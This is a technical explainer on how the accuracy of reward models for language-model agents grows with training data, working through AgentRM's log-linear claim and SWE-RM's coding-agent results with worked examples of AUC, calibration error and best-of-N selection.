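# How Reward-Model Accuracy Grows with Training Data in Agent Tasks

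## How a reward model scores an agent's work, and how its accuracy is measured

A language-model agent is a large language model that can act on something outside itself, such as a website, a code repository, a desktop or a robot. Software shows the model the current situation, the model writes an action, and the software carries it out and shows the result. This loop repeats until the task ends or the steps run out. The same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. A reward model is a second model, trained on labelled examples to score how well the agent is doing. Developers can use its scores to pick the best of several attempts, or as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes the agent's high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Papers on coding agents usually call a reward model a verifier.

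Labelling examples takes time and money, so developers want to know how much each additional batch improves accuracy. The answer depends on how examples and accuracy are defined, and papers differ on both.

### One shopping task

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, have puffy soles and cost less than 90 dollars. The agent can type a search or click on something: a product title, a colour, a page of details, the "Buy" button. Buying ends the attempt, and a program then compares the product with a hidden specification, which for these sneakers has four items (waterproof, soft sole, colour, price):

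reward = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is right) / (attributes wanted + options wanted + 1)

Choosing the right sneakers in the wrong colour gives a reward of (2 + 0 + 1)/4, or three quarters. The type factor lowers the reward for a product that has the listed attributes but is the wrong kind. An attempt counts as a success only if its reward is 1.

A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, from the instruction to the purchase. *AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the log-linear claim, defines a state as the record up to a given step, meaning the instruction plus every action and observation so far. *WebShop* uses the word more narrowly, for a single web page. Under the *AgentRM* definition, an agent that searches, opens a product, picks a colour and buys passes through five states, counting the start and the finish. A dataset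 of 4,000 states could therefore come from 800 such shopping trips, and the states of one trip share much of their text.

### Scoring a whole attempt or a single step

An outcome reward model gives a finished trajectory one score. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained one for coding agents. It reads the agent's entire attempt to fix a bug and answers yes or no to whether the fix worked. The score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), a number between 0 and 1.

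A process reward model scores each step, and researchers define that score in two ways. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, and Xia and colleagues define it as the reward the agent can expect from that point on. *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a benchmark for agents that operate a desktop computer, instead counts a step as correct if it raises the chance of success. Suppose the agent buys the right sneakers 40% of the time from the results page, and 70% of the time once it has opened a waterproof pair. The click that opens the pair scores 0.7 under the first definition and counts as correct under the second, because it raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points.

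Step scores can reveal a mistake before an attempt ends. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) compares a won and a lost attempt at the same WebShop task. The opened product and the purchase both scored above 0.9 in the won attempt and below 0.1 in the lost one, so the low score appeared when the agent opened the wrong product, before it bought anything. An outcome model gives no score until the end. It can also score flawed attempts too highly. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), outcome labels are relatively easy to collect, but they reward attempts that contain errors and still reach the correct answer.

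The alternative to training a reward model is an LLM judge, a language model that is only prompted to assess the attempt. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), for example, gave judges the goal, a record of a web agent's actions and the final page, and asked whether the agent had succeeded. Xia and colleagues built their reward model and their judge from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so comparing the two is a fairly clean test of what the training adds.

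Most comparisons are less clean, and a trained reward model is not always more accurate than a prompted judge. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested existing reward models and prompted judges on pairs of trajectories from tool-using agents. The best judge picked the better trajectory 69.96% of the time and the best reward model that outputs a single score did so 69.21% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. What a reward model was trained on, and how closely that resembles the task at hand, seems to matter at least as much as whether it was trained at all.

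### Where the labels come from

Researchers trust human labels most, though even experts sometimes disagree. Six experts labelled the 1,302 web trajectories in *AgentRewardBench*. A second annotator checked a portion of these, and the two annotators agreed 89.3% of the time on whether the agent had succeeded.

Some environments produce their own labels. *WebShop* computes a reward automatically with a formula, but only at the end of the task. To label a state in the middle, Xia and colleagues let an agent finish the task several times from that state and average the rewards. If three continuations earn 1 and a fourth earns 0, the label is 0.75. Choudhury instead averages the rewards of all recorded attempts that took the same action in the same state. Both kinds of label depend on the agent as well as the state, since a stronger agent would recover from more bad states.

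For code, the labels usually come from unit tests, short programs that check whether the software now behaves as it should. Shum and colleagues labelled about 100,000 usable trajectories this way. They acknowledge that some tests are too strict or have little to do with the fault, which is partly why they dropped tasks that no attempt had solved.

Web benchmarks rely on hand-written rules, which are stricter than people. Lù and colleagues found that only 55.9% of the attempts that experts considered successful passed the official rules. Of the attempts that did pass, experts considered 83.8% successful.

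Stronger language models can also do the labelling. *CUARewardBench* includes an open reward model trained on 860 trajectories labelled by GPT-4o. Wang and colleagues used a panel of three language models, threw out the cases that stayed ambiguous, and had two people check 291 of the resulting pairs.

Errors in the labels can distort a scaling curve. If a tenth of the test labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model will score 90%. If a curve flattens just below 90%, the label errors are limiting the measured accuracy, and the plateau reveals little about whether more training data would help.

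### Four measures

**Pairwise accuracy** is the fraction of pairs that the model orders correctly. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports accuracies between 0.614 and 0.650 for four prompted models on pairs of robot trajectories. Random guessing scores 0.500, so the best of the four is less than a third of the way from guessing to a perfect score of 1.000.

**AUC** is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. If two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in three of the four success–failure pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 0.75.

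Researchers usually compute pairwise accuracy within each task and AUC over all tasks pooled together. A reward model can raise its pooled AUC by recognising easy tasks, but this doesn't help it choose between two attempts at the same task. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.79 and a within-task AUC of 0.75 on a set of coding tasks.

**Calibration error**, or ECE, treats the scores as probabilities. It sorts attempts into bins by score and averages the gap between promise and result:

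ECE = sum over bins of (share of attempts in the bin) × |success rate − mean score|

If 100 attempts score 0.9 and 60 of them succeed, the gap between the score and the success rate is 0.3. If another 100 score 0.2 and 20 succeed, there is no gap, and the expected calibration error (ECE) over all 200 is 0.15. Halving every score would change the ECE but not the AUC. Calibration matters most when the score is used as a training reward, because training then depends on the score's size as well as its rank.

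**Best-of-N success** is the chance that the highest-scoring of N attempts succeeds. For questions with definite answers, *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) describes it as the fraction of problems on which the selected answer is right. Where rewards are partial, as in *WebShop*, papers report the average reward of the selected attempts instead. Choudhury applies best-of-N to single actions, sampling several candidates at each turn and keeping the highest-scoring one, so the resulting figures are not comparable with those for selection among whole attempts.

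### Why best-of-N success is not the reward model's accuracy

Best-of-N uses only the highest-scored attempt. In the AUC example above, that attempt is a success, so selection works even though the AUC is only 0.75. If there are instead five successes and five failures, and one failure scores highest while the other four score lowest, the AUC rises to 20/25, or 0.80, but best-of-N picks a failure. AUC and best-of-N performance can also diverge in real models. Shum and colleagues describe two verifiers with nearly equal best-of-N gains whose AUCs differ by 0.095.

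The larger problem is that best-of-N success also measures the agent. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time and its attempts are independent. Choosing at random among five attempts gives 50%. Oracle selection, which always finds a success if there is one, fails only when all five attempts fail, so it gives

1 − (1 − 0.5)⁵ = 31/32 ≈ 96.9%.

A real selector usually performs somewhere in between, but it can do worse than chance if it rewards the wrong behaviour. Wang and colleagues observed judges that favoured agents making unnecessary tool calls, and a selector with that bias may pick failed attempts over successful ones. The worst possible selector succeeds only when all five attempts do, about 3% of the time.

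Iyengar splits the result into two factors: the probability that a correct attempt exists, times the probability that the selector picks it, given that it exists. The reward model has no influence on whether a correct attempt exists. Iyengar also derives a formula for a simple verifier that accepts or rejects each attempt, where the system then submits one of the accepted attempts at random and counts as failing if there are none:

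success = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that the verifier accepts it, correct or not. Take a verifier that accepts 80% of correct attempts and 20% of wrong ones, which amounts to an AUC of 0.80 if ties count as half, and give it three different agents with N = 5:

| Agent solves the task | Random choice | This verifier | Oracle |
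|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 10% | 23.9% | 41.0% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 77.5% | 96.9% |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |

Every row uses the same verifier. Changing N also changes the results, but only up to a limit. With the middle agent, the result cannot exceed 80% however many attempts the verifier scores, because a fifth of the attempts it accepts are wrong.

The 96.9% figure assumes that the agent has the same chance of solving every task. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, its average is still 50%, but oracle selection also scores 50%, so no reward model can help. Real agents fall between these cases. Iyengar cites a language model that solves mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, oracle selection would score 96% after ten tries. Using the measured solve rate for each problem,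 it scores 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Log-linear growth and saturation

A data-scaling curve plots one of these measures, y, against the amount of training data, D, while everything else stays fixed. The trend is log-linear if

y = a + b log D.

With logarithms to base 2, b is the number of points that each doubling of the training data adds. If b is 2, going from 1,000 examples to 2,000 adds two points, and so does going from 500,000 to a million. The line rises steadily on a logarithmic axis, but the second gain takes 500 times as many additional examples as the first. The rise can't continue indefinitely, because success rates can't exceed 100%, and best-of-N success has a lower limit, the oracle's success rate.

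Saturation means that further doublings add less and less as y nears a ceiling. A common formula is

y = ceiling − A × D^(−α),

which restates for accuracy what Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, write for a model's error: it falls as a power of the amount of data towards a floor that more data cannot remove. They add that this describes only the middle of the curve, since with very little data a model does no better than a best guess. Each doubling multiplies the remaining gap by 2^(−α). With α = 0.5 and a gap of 20 points, three doublings add 5.9, 4.1 and 2.9 points, a bend that is easy to see. With α = 0.1 and a gap of 30 points they add 2.0, 1.9 and 1.7, and on a short, noisy curve that is very hard to tell from a straight line.

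Xia and colleagues report that performance grows log-linearly with training data, without signs of saturation, and that about 4,000 states were enough to beat a prompted judge. They measure the average task performance of one agent choosing among five attempts, so their results depend on the agent and the number of attempts, N, as well as on the reward model. The questions are whether growth stays log-linear with other agents, tasks and measures and with much more data, and how few labelled examples a reward model needs to beat a prompted judge, which needs none.

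## AgentRM: the experiment behind the log-linear claim

The experiment grew out of a problem with fine-tuning. Xia and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter agent on WebShop alone and found that its WebShop score rose by 3.6 points, while its scores in two other simulated environments fell by 34 and 44 points. They suspected that the training made familiar actions more probable at the expense of unfamiliar ones. They expected a reward model to work better in new environments because it only predicts a number and doesn't write actions. The data-size curve was a side analysis in this larger study of generalisation.

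The training data came from three environments: WebShop, ALFWorld (household tasks such as cleaning or heating an object) and SciWorld (simulated science experiments). All three compute rewards automatically, so nobody had to label anything by hand.

### How a tree search labels a state

The method needs an agent that succeeds reasonably often, because a search that finds only failures would label every state zero. Xia and colleagues therefore fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on an expert agent's solutions to 3,138 tasks. They then had it explore another 12,092 tasks without demonstrations: 8,488 from WebShop, 2,491 from ALFWorld and 1,113 from SciWorld.

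The search builds a tree for each task. Each node is a state, the root is the starting state, and each branch is an action. Each node stores a running estimate V of future reward and a count N of visits. The search repeats four stages 40 times.

The first stage, selection, picks a state to explore. Starting at the root, the search moves to the child with the highest upper confidence bound (UCB),

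UCB = V(child) + c × √( log N(parent) / (1 + N(child)) ),

and continues until it reaches a state with no children. The first term favours states that have paid off so far, and the second favours states with few visits. The constant c, here 0.5, sets the balance. Suppose the parent has 20 visits. A child with V = 0.8 and 12 visits gets 0.80 + 0.24 = 1.04. A child with V = 0.6 and only two visits gets 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10, so the search goes there.

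In the expansion stage, the agent samples five actions from the selected state, and the search merges any that are identical. Simulation comes next. From each new state the agent plays on to the end of the task once, always choosing its most probable words, and the reward it earns becomes that state's first V. Backpropagation then passes the new values up the tree:

V ← (V × N + sum of the new values) / (N + k)

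N ← N + k

Here k is the number of distinct new states. If a state had V = 0.5 after four visits and three new states earn rewards of 1, 1 and 0, its V becomes (2 + 2)/7, or about 0.57.

After the search, Xia and colleagues discard states with fewer than three visits and use the remaining values as labels. Their reward model is another LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with a value head, an output layer that produces a single number instead of the next word. Training minimises the mean squared error over the n labelled states:

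L = (1/n) × Σ (predicted V − labelled V)²

These labels only approximate the reward that the agent could expect from a state. The search returns more often to promising branches, which pulls the averages up. Merging also distorts them, because an action the agent proposes four times out of five counts the same as one it proposes once. More training data would not correct either bias, because every label comes from the same procedure. The biases may do little harm in best-of-N selection, which only requires ranking the candidates correctly.

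Producing the labels also takes a lot of computation, because forty rounds with up to five new states each can require 200 simulated endings for a single task.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Xia and colleagues call the model trained on these values the explicit reward model. They compare it with an implicit reward model, which needs no labels for intermediate states. The agent makes 16 complete attempts at each task, and training uses only the final rewards. The score of action a in state s is

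r(s, a) = β × log [ π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ],

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the action and π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. The step scores add up to a score for the whole attempt, and training moves that total towards the reward the attempt earned.

This experiment uses β = 0.05, so an action that the trained model makes four times as probable as the reference model does scores 0.07. For a fully successful attempt to score 1, the logarithms of these probability ratios must add up to 20 across its steps. The implicit score estimates how much a step improves the agent's prospects, whereas the explicit score estimates the reward still to come.

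### Best-of-5 on nine tasks

For the main test, Xia and colleagues used LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct as the agent, without further fine-tuning. The agent made five attempts at each task, and the reward model picked one. The reward model had not been trained on six of the nine environments: BabyAI (moving through a grid world and handling objects), Jericho (text adventures), PDDL (planning puzzles), Maze, ToolQuery (looking up weather, films and academic records) and ToolOperation (editing to-do lists and spreadsheets). The greedy column gives the score of a single attempt in which the agent always chooses the most probable next word.

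| Environment (test tasks) | Greedy | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (200) | 57.8 | 60.5 | 62.4 |
| ALFWorld (134) | 51.1 | 61.8 | 67.7 |
| SciWorld (90) | 48.5 | 35.4 | 50.1 |
| *Average, training environments* | 53.7 | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| BabyAI (112) | 52.1 | 58.2 | 70.6 |
| Jericho (20) | 22.5 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| PDDL (60) | 37.7 | 26.0 | 33.3 |
| Maze (25) | 52.0 | 68.0 | 80.0 |
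| ToolQuery (60) | 76.1 | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| ToolOperation (40) | 41.6 | 38.8 | 43.9 |
| *Average, unseen environments* | 50.7 | 52.6 | 60.5 |
| All nine, as reported | 52.7 | 54.7 | 61.5 |

The two averages in italics weight each environment by its number of test tasks. The same calculation over all nine environments gives 52.4, 54.3 and 61.1, slightly below the reported figures.

Surprisingly, the explicit model helped more in the unseen environments (9.8 points) than in the training ones (7.8), but most of the unseen gain comes from two environments. BabyAI rose by 18.5 points, and Xia and colleagues point out that it resembles ALFWorld and SciWorld. Maze rose by 28 points, or seven more mazes out of 25. The gain averages only 1.9 points over the other four unseen environments, and the PDDL score fell.

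The gain over greedy is also an imperfect measure of the reward model's contribution, because sampled attempts can be worse on average than a greedy one, and the comparison includes no score for picking one of the five at random. On SciWorld, the implicit model's choices scored 13 points below greedy. If the sampled attempts there were poor, the explicit model may have selected quite well even though it gained only 1.6 points over greedy.

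Xia and colleagues also applied the explicit model to the fine-tuned agent in the three training environments. Best-of-5 raised the agent's score from 61.4 to 71.0 on WebShop, from 71.6 to 94.8 on ALFWorld and from 66.6 to 76.1 on SciWorld. Beam search raised the scores further, to 75.3, 96.3 and 82.6. It scores 25 candidate states at each step and continues from the best five, so it can drop a bad attempt early. This test used different versions of ALFWorld and SciWorld, so the scores are not comparable with those in the table.

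### The data-size curve

The curve shows the nine-task average for best-of-5 at four training-set sizes: 4,000, 48,000, 196,000 and 353,000 states. Xia and colleagues state a number only for the smallest set, 57.6, which is already above the 52.1 of their prompted judge. The 61.5 from the main comparison presumably belongs to the largest set, although they don't say so. If it does, performance rose by 3.9 points while the data grew 88-fold:

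slope = (61.5 − 57.6) / log₂(353,000 / 4,000) = 3.9 / 6.46 ≈ 0.6 points per doubling

The gain is 2.0 points for every tenfold increase in training data. On 741 test tasks, each doubling adds the equivalent of four or five completed tasks, and the gain over the entire curve is equivalent to about 29. Another 3.9 points at the same rate would take about 31 million states, most of which would have to come from new environments or much longer searches of the same tasks.

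The four sizes are unevenly spaced, with no measurements between 4,000 and 48,000 states, a gap that covers more than half of the logarithmic range. The two largest sets are less than one doubling apart, and a straight-line fit would put their results only half a point apart. Saturation would be most advanced between these two sets but would barely show. Xia and colleagues give no error bars and mention no repeated training runs, so a slight curve is hard to rule out.

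A small change in the reward model's input can also shift the average score by about half a point. The input normally consists of the agent's written reasoning, its actions and the environment's responses, except the response to the latest action. Adding that response raised the average from 61.5 to 62.0. With only the actions as input, the average fell to 58.3. A straight line through the two known scores would reach 58.3 at about 9,000 states.

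Xia and colleagues also measured the reward model's pairwise accuracy on the six unseen environments, but they don't report it at different training-set sizes. Accuracy may have grown faster than the task scores, or flattened while the scores still rose. They plot oracle selection only for PDDL, so it is also unclear how far above 61.5 perfect selection among five attempts would have scored.

### How many tasks are in 4,000 states?

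If the 353,000 states came from all 12,092 tasks, each task contributed about 29 on average. That would fit the search procedure, because 40 rounds can expand at most 40 states per task, and states the search never expanded would usually have too few visits to be kept.

The 29 states from one tree share text, as the states of a single attempt do. Their labels also overlap, because backpropagation makes a parent's value partly an average of its children's values. A reward model can therefore learn less from these states than from 29 states from different tasks.

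How much this affects the curve depends on how Xia and colleagues drew the smaller training sets, which they don't specify. They could have picked individual states at random, or picked tasks and used every state from each. The table shows both cases, assuming trees of equal size. The two middle scores in its second column are linear interpolations between 57.6 and 61.5, not measurements.

| States | Score on a straight line | Tasks covered, picking states | Tasks covered, picking whole trees |
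|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 57.6 | about 3,400 | about 140 |
| 48,000 | 59.8 | about 11,900 | about 1,600 |
| 196,000 | 61.0 | 12,092 | about 6,700 |
| 353,000 | 61.5 | 12,092 | 12,092 |

If AgentRM sampled individual states, the smallest set covered more than a quarter of the tasks and the set of 48,000 covered nearly all of them. Any improvement after that came from more states of the same tasks. If it sampled whole trees, about 140 tasks were enough to beat the prompted judge, which would be a far more impressive result. The rest of the curve would then show the benefit of adding tasks. A developer deciding whether to write new tasks or search the existing ones for longer would draw opposite conclusions from the two cases.

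In both cases, "4,000 states" leaves out part of the cost. The agent that explored the tasks had first learned from 3,138 expert demonstrations.

### More states or more environments?

Xia and colleagues also trained separate reward models, each on a single environment. The table shows how much each model changed the best-of-5 score in each environment, in points.

| Reward model trained on | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
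|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +9.0 | +5.7 | +16.3 |
| ALFWorld | −2.1 | +7.0 | −0.1 |
| SciWorld | 0.0 | +4.8 | +14.4 |

The reward model trained on WebShop's shopping tasks judged SciWorld's science experiments better than the model trained on SciWorld did. This may be partly because WebShop supplied 70% of the tasks, though its attempts are also much shorter, averaging about three turns compared with 15 in SciWorld. The model trained on ALFWorld transferred worst. Xia and colleagues attribute this to its labels, because their version of ALFWorld rewards only complete success while the other two environments give partial credit. If they are right, the amount of information in each label matters as well as the number of labels.

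Across the nine environments, the reward model trained on all three training environments usually beat the models trained on just one. AgentRM presents this as evidence that variety in the training data helps, but the combined model also had more data than any of the others. A cleaner comparison would hold the total fixed, for example by using 48,000 states from one environment against 16,000 from each of three.

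Another result suggests that a reward model can do without data from the environment it is tested on. Xia and colleagues removed all ALFWorld data, retrained the reward model, and tested it on ALFWorld again. They report a success rate of 54.5% and a progress score of 67.7, both the same as before. Two separately trained models rarely agree to the decimal on two measures, so the figures deserve some suspicion. If they are correct, training on nearly 2,500 ALFWorld tasks did not make the reward model any more useful on ALFWorld. AgentGym, an agent fine-tuned on several environments, fell from 76.9 to 28.7 in the same test.

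In discussing the limits of their work, Xia and colleagues cite the data-size curve as a reason to expect gains from adding environments. The curve is weak support for this because it shows the effect of adding states, which, judging by their description, all come from the same three environments. The single-environment results are more relevant, but they confound the variety of environments with the quantity of data.

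### Training the agent on the same amount of data

Xia and colleagues also compared training a reward model with using the data to train the agent directly. Agents learn from whole trajectories and the reward model learns from states, so the two training sets differ greatly in size and the researchers had to match them. For one comparison, they cut the reward model's data to about 4,000 states. For the other, they used successful attempts from the search trees to expand the agent's data to about 48,000 examples. At both sizes, the reward model gave a higher nine-task average than training the agent directly.

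However, the agent gets more information than the reward model from the same number of examples, because it learns from every action in a trajectory, while the reward model learns to predict only one number per state. At test time, selection by reward model has the advantage because it uses five attempts per task.

The choice of test environments matters even more. When Xia and colleagues trained and tested on the same environment, fine-tuning the agent raised scores by 20 points on average, and training a reward model raised them by 10. In the other two environments, fine-tuning lowered scores by 33 points on average, while the reward model raised them by 4. Six of the nine test environments were unseen, which favours the reward model. ATLAS, an agent fine-tuned on seven of the nine environments, averaged 64.9 without a reward model, compared with 61.5 for the explicit model. It scored below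 the untrained agent in Jericho and PDDL, the two environments it had not trained on.

### Other agents and more attempts

All the training states came from one 8-billion-parameter agent, but Xia and colleagues applied the reward model to five other agents without retraining it. AgentGen, in the table below, is a LLaMA-3-8B model fine-tuned on synthetic tasks.

| Agent | Greedy | Best-of-5 | Reported gain |
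|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 19.2 | 2.9 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 36.7 | 43.5 | 6.8 |
| AgentGen | 38.6 | 44.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.1 | 59.3 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 52.7 | 61.5 | 8.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 62.4 | 74.9 | 12.6 |

The same reward model added between 2.9 and 12.6 points depending on the agent, a wider range than the 3.9-point gain that seems to have come from 88 times as much data. The slope of 0.6 points per doubling therefore describes only LLaMA-3-8B with five attempts. A stronger agent might well show a steeper curve, since its five attempts probably include a good one more often, but Xia and colleagues plotted the curve for only one agent.

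Where the gains occur also depends on the agent. Weighted by the number of test tasks, the 70-billion-parameter agent's gains from the reward model were about 16 points in the training environments and 7 in the unseen ones, whereas the 8-billion-parameter agent gained more in the unseen ones. With Qwen2.5-14B, the reward model raised the overall average but cut the ToolQuery score from 80.0 to 48.3.

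On PDDL, Xia and colleagues increased the number of attempts, N, from 8 to 128. The explicit model's choices kept improving, while the implicit model's eventually got worse.

In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) found that models that predict only future reward, a group in which they include AgentRM, tend to stop improving or get worse as the number of attempts grows. They tested a 3-billion-parameter agent on WebShop using beam search, keeping two, four or eight states and trying the same number of actions from each. A value model of this type gave success rates of 50.5%, 59.0% and 54.5%. Their own reward model, which also learns how much the value changes from one step to the next, reached 61.0%, 72.5% and 76.0%.

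This is only indirect evidence against AgentRM, because the value model in their comparison learned from labels that spread an attempt's final reward over its steps, without a tree search. The decline also did not occur with a half-billion-parameter agent, where the same type of model improved at every width, from 30.0% to 57.5%.

Xi and colleagues also tested a way to label steps that uses fewer tokens. The usual method, like AgentRM's, plays the task to the end from intermediate states. Temporal-difference learning instead reuses complete attempts, and corrects the model's estimate at each step using the final reward and the model's estimates for later steps. On WebShop, the usual method took 1.9 times as many sampled tokens, and its reward model reached 72% success at best-of-64, against 74% for temporal-difference learning. The test had only 100 tasks, so the gap in success is two tasks,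 and the difference in tokens is the firmer result.

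## Coding agents: reward models trained on 500 to 100,000 trajectories

AgentRM's curve has four points and one measure, the average reward of the selected attempts. Shum and colleagues covered a wider range of training-set sizes for coding agents, from 500 to about 100,000 trajectories, and measured selection, AUC and calibration error. Their examples are also much longer than AgentRM's. Most of their test trajectories are 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads), and each whole trajectory gets a single label from unit tests.

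### From 2,636 trajectories to 100,000

The method goes back to *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They collected 2,438 bug-fixing tasks from 11 Python projects, let agents attempt them, and ran the unit tests. They then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter language model on 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures to read an attempt and answer YES or NO. The score, which SWE-RM later used too, is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO, so probabilities of 0.6 for YES and 0.2 for NO give 0.75.

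With one attempt per issue, the agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real, human-checked software issues. With the reward model choosing among 16 attempts, the agent solved 32.0%. Oracle selection, which picks a correct attempt whenever there is one, would have reached 42.8%.

Two of their findings are easy to confuse with AgentRM's claim. The roughly log-linear rise they report is with the number of attempts sampled, and the lack of saturation is in training the agent, on at most 491 trajectories. They did not vary the amount of reward-model data separately from its composition. Training the reward model on attempts by their own agent, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave about 27% at best-of-8, while using only the two stronger models' attempts gave a plateau near 22%. The combined set was also larger, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

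Shum and colleagues kept the YES-or-NO format but worked at a larger scale. They collected more than 400,000 attempts by Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of Qwen3-Coder, the smaller Flash and the larger Max. The tasks came from four collections covering about 170 code repositories. Filtering left about 100,000 attempts. The reward model is a mixture-of-experts network with 30 billion parameters, of which it uses 3 billion for each token. Training it on the full set took about 20 hours on four servers.

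For the test, each agent made 32 attempts at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. AUC and calibration error were calculated from all 16,000 attempts. When the final model, SWE-RM, chose one of the 32 attempts at each task, the success rate rose from 51.6% to 62.0% for Flash and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Max.

### Selection flattens after about 25,000 trajectories

To test the effect of data size, Shum and colleagues drew smaller training sets uniformly from the different agents and task collections, so the mix should stay roughly constant as the size changes. As the number of candidates rose towards 32, models trained on more than 20,000 trajectories generally selected better, while some trained on fewer than 5,000 got worse. Selection improved with more training data up to about 25,000 trajectories, and they report diminishing returns from there to 100,000.

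A log-linear curve also has "diminishing returns", since each additional trajectory adds less than the one before. Going from 500 to 25,000 trajectories takes 5.6 doublings and going from 25,000 to 100,000 takes two, so a log-linear curve would show most of its rise in the first range. Shum and colleagues contrast the two ranges in a way that suggests real flattening, but they do not state the success rate at each size. Their result is therefore evidence against steady log-linear growth in selection, but it does not show how much the growth slowed.

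The calibration error was 0.481 with 500 training trajectories, seven times the error with 100,000, which was therefore about 0.07. If every doubling of the data reduced the error by the same proportion, about 22%, the error fell from roughly 0.115 at 25,000 trajectories to 0.07 at 100,000. Calibration would then have kept improving after selection of the best attempt had nearly stopped improving. But the discussion gives errors only for the two ends of the range, and those two errors would also fit a curve that fell steeply at first and was flat by 25,000. The plotted score distributions do show successes and failures separating more clearly with more data, which suggests that the additional trajectories were useful for something other than picking the top attempt.

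### How one high score spoils best-of-N

Shum and colleagues attribute the decline in the small-data models to unfamiliar attempts. The more candidates a model scores, the more likely that one is unlike anything in its training data, and a single wrong attempt with an inflated score is enough to fail the task.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an agent solves a task half the time, and its reward model ranks attempts perfectly except that 2% of wrong attempts score above every correct one. Each attempt then has a 1% chance of being one of these misleading failures and a 49% chance of being an ordinary failure. Selection succeeds if there is no misleading failure and at least one correct attempt:

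success = 0.99ᴺ − 0.49ᴺ

| Attempts (N) | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 50% | 74.0% | 92.8% | 85.1% | 72.5% |

Success peaks at six attempts and then falls, and is lower with 32 attempts than with two. This happens even though the reward model has an AUC of 0.98, meaning it misorders only 2% of success–failure pairs.

The number of candidates therefore affects the shape of a data-scaling curve. If more training data mainly removes rare, extreme errors, the benefit will be small at best-of-5, which AgentRM used, and large at best-of-32. Slopes measured at best-of-5 and best-of-32 are not comparable, even if both are in points per doubling.

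### Similar AUCs with different selection, and the reverse

Shum and colleagues also tested earlier reward models on the same attempts, including the SWE-Gym model, trained on 2,636 trajectories, and one from DeepSWE, a project that trained a coding agent by reinforcement learning. The table shows the results on attempts by Flash, which solves 51.6% of tasks in a single attempt.

| Reward model | AUC | Calibration error | Best-of-32 |
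|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 0.776 | 0.223 | 51.2% |
| DeepSWE | 0.758 | 0.124 | 53.2% |
| SWE-RM | 0.783 | 0.051 | 62.0% |

The SWE-Gym model nearly matches SWE-RM on AUC, but using it to choose among a new agent's attempts gives no better results than making one attempt. It added 11.4 points for the agent whose attempts helped to train it. The number of labelled trajectories needed to train a reward model therefore evidently depends on how closely the new agent's attempts resemble those in the training data. Length is one likely difference, since the SWE-Gym model can process only 32,000 tokens.

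The opposite case is the pair of early models that Shum and colleagues call verifiers A and B. Each was trained on 20,000 trajectories, and they improved selection by similar amounts, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but A's AUC was 0.095 higher and its calibration error was a third of B's. On eight randomly chosen tasks, A consistently scored successes high and failures low, while B's scores for the two overlapped. When each model supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent trained with A improved smoothly, while training with B became unstable and collapsed.

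Since both had 20,000 trajectories, the amount of data can't explain the difference. A's data had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and task collections. B's had one success for every four failures, and all of it came from Claude Sonnet 4 working on tasks from one collection, SWE-rebench. In separate experiments, changing the ratio or the mix of agents shifted AUC by less than 0.03, and training on SWE-rebench alone worked slightly better than training on a mixture. These effects don't add up to 0.095, so either they compound or AUC varies a good deal between training runs.

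### Why reinforcement learning needs more than good selection

Selection uses only the highest-scoring attempt, whereas reinforcement learning uses the scores of all of them. In the simplest version, the average change to the agent is

update = E[ r(τ) × ∇ log π(τ) ]

where τ is an attempt, r(τ) is its score and π(τ) is the probability that the agent produces it. The term ∇ log π(τ) is the direction in which to change the agent's parameters to make that attempt more probable. The ideal reward would be 1 for every correct attempt and 0 for every wrong one.

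Shum and colleagues link each measure to a different departure from this ideal. When best-of-N selection picks a failed attempt, that attempt has the highest reward in its group, so training reinforces it most. AUC also takes the other attempts into account, since 1 − AUC is the share of success–failure pairs in which the failure gets the higher reward. Calibration error reflects rewards that are systematically higher or lower than an attempt's real chance of success.

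Their argument about AUC is persuasive, but the one about calibration goes too far. They derive that a perfectly calibrated reward model would give the same average update as the true labels. But if the agent succeeds half the time, a reward model that scores every attempt 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, and the agent learns nothing from it because every attempt earns the same reward. The derivation would also need the assumption that, among attempts with the same score, success is unrelated to the direction of the update.

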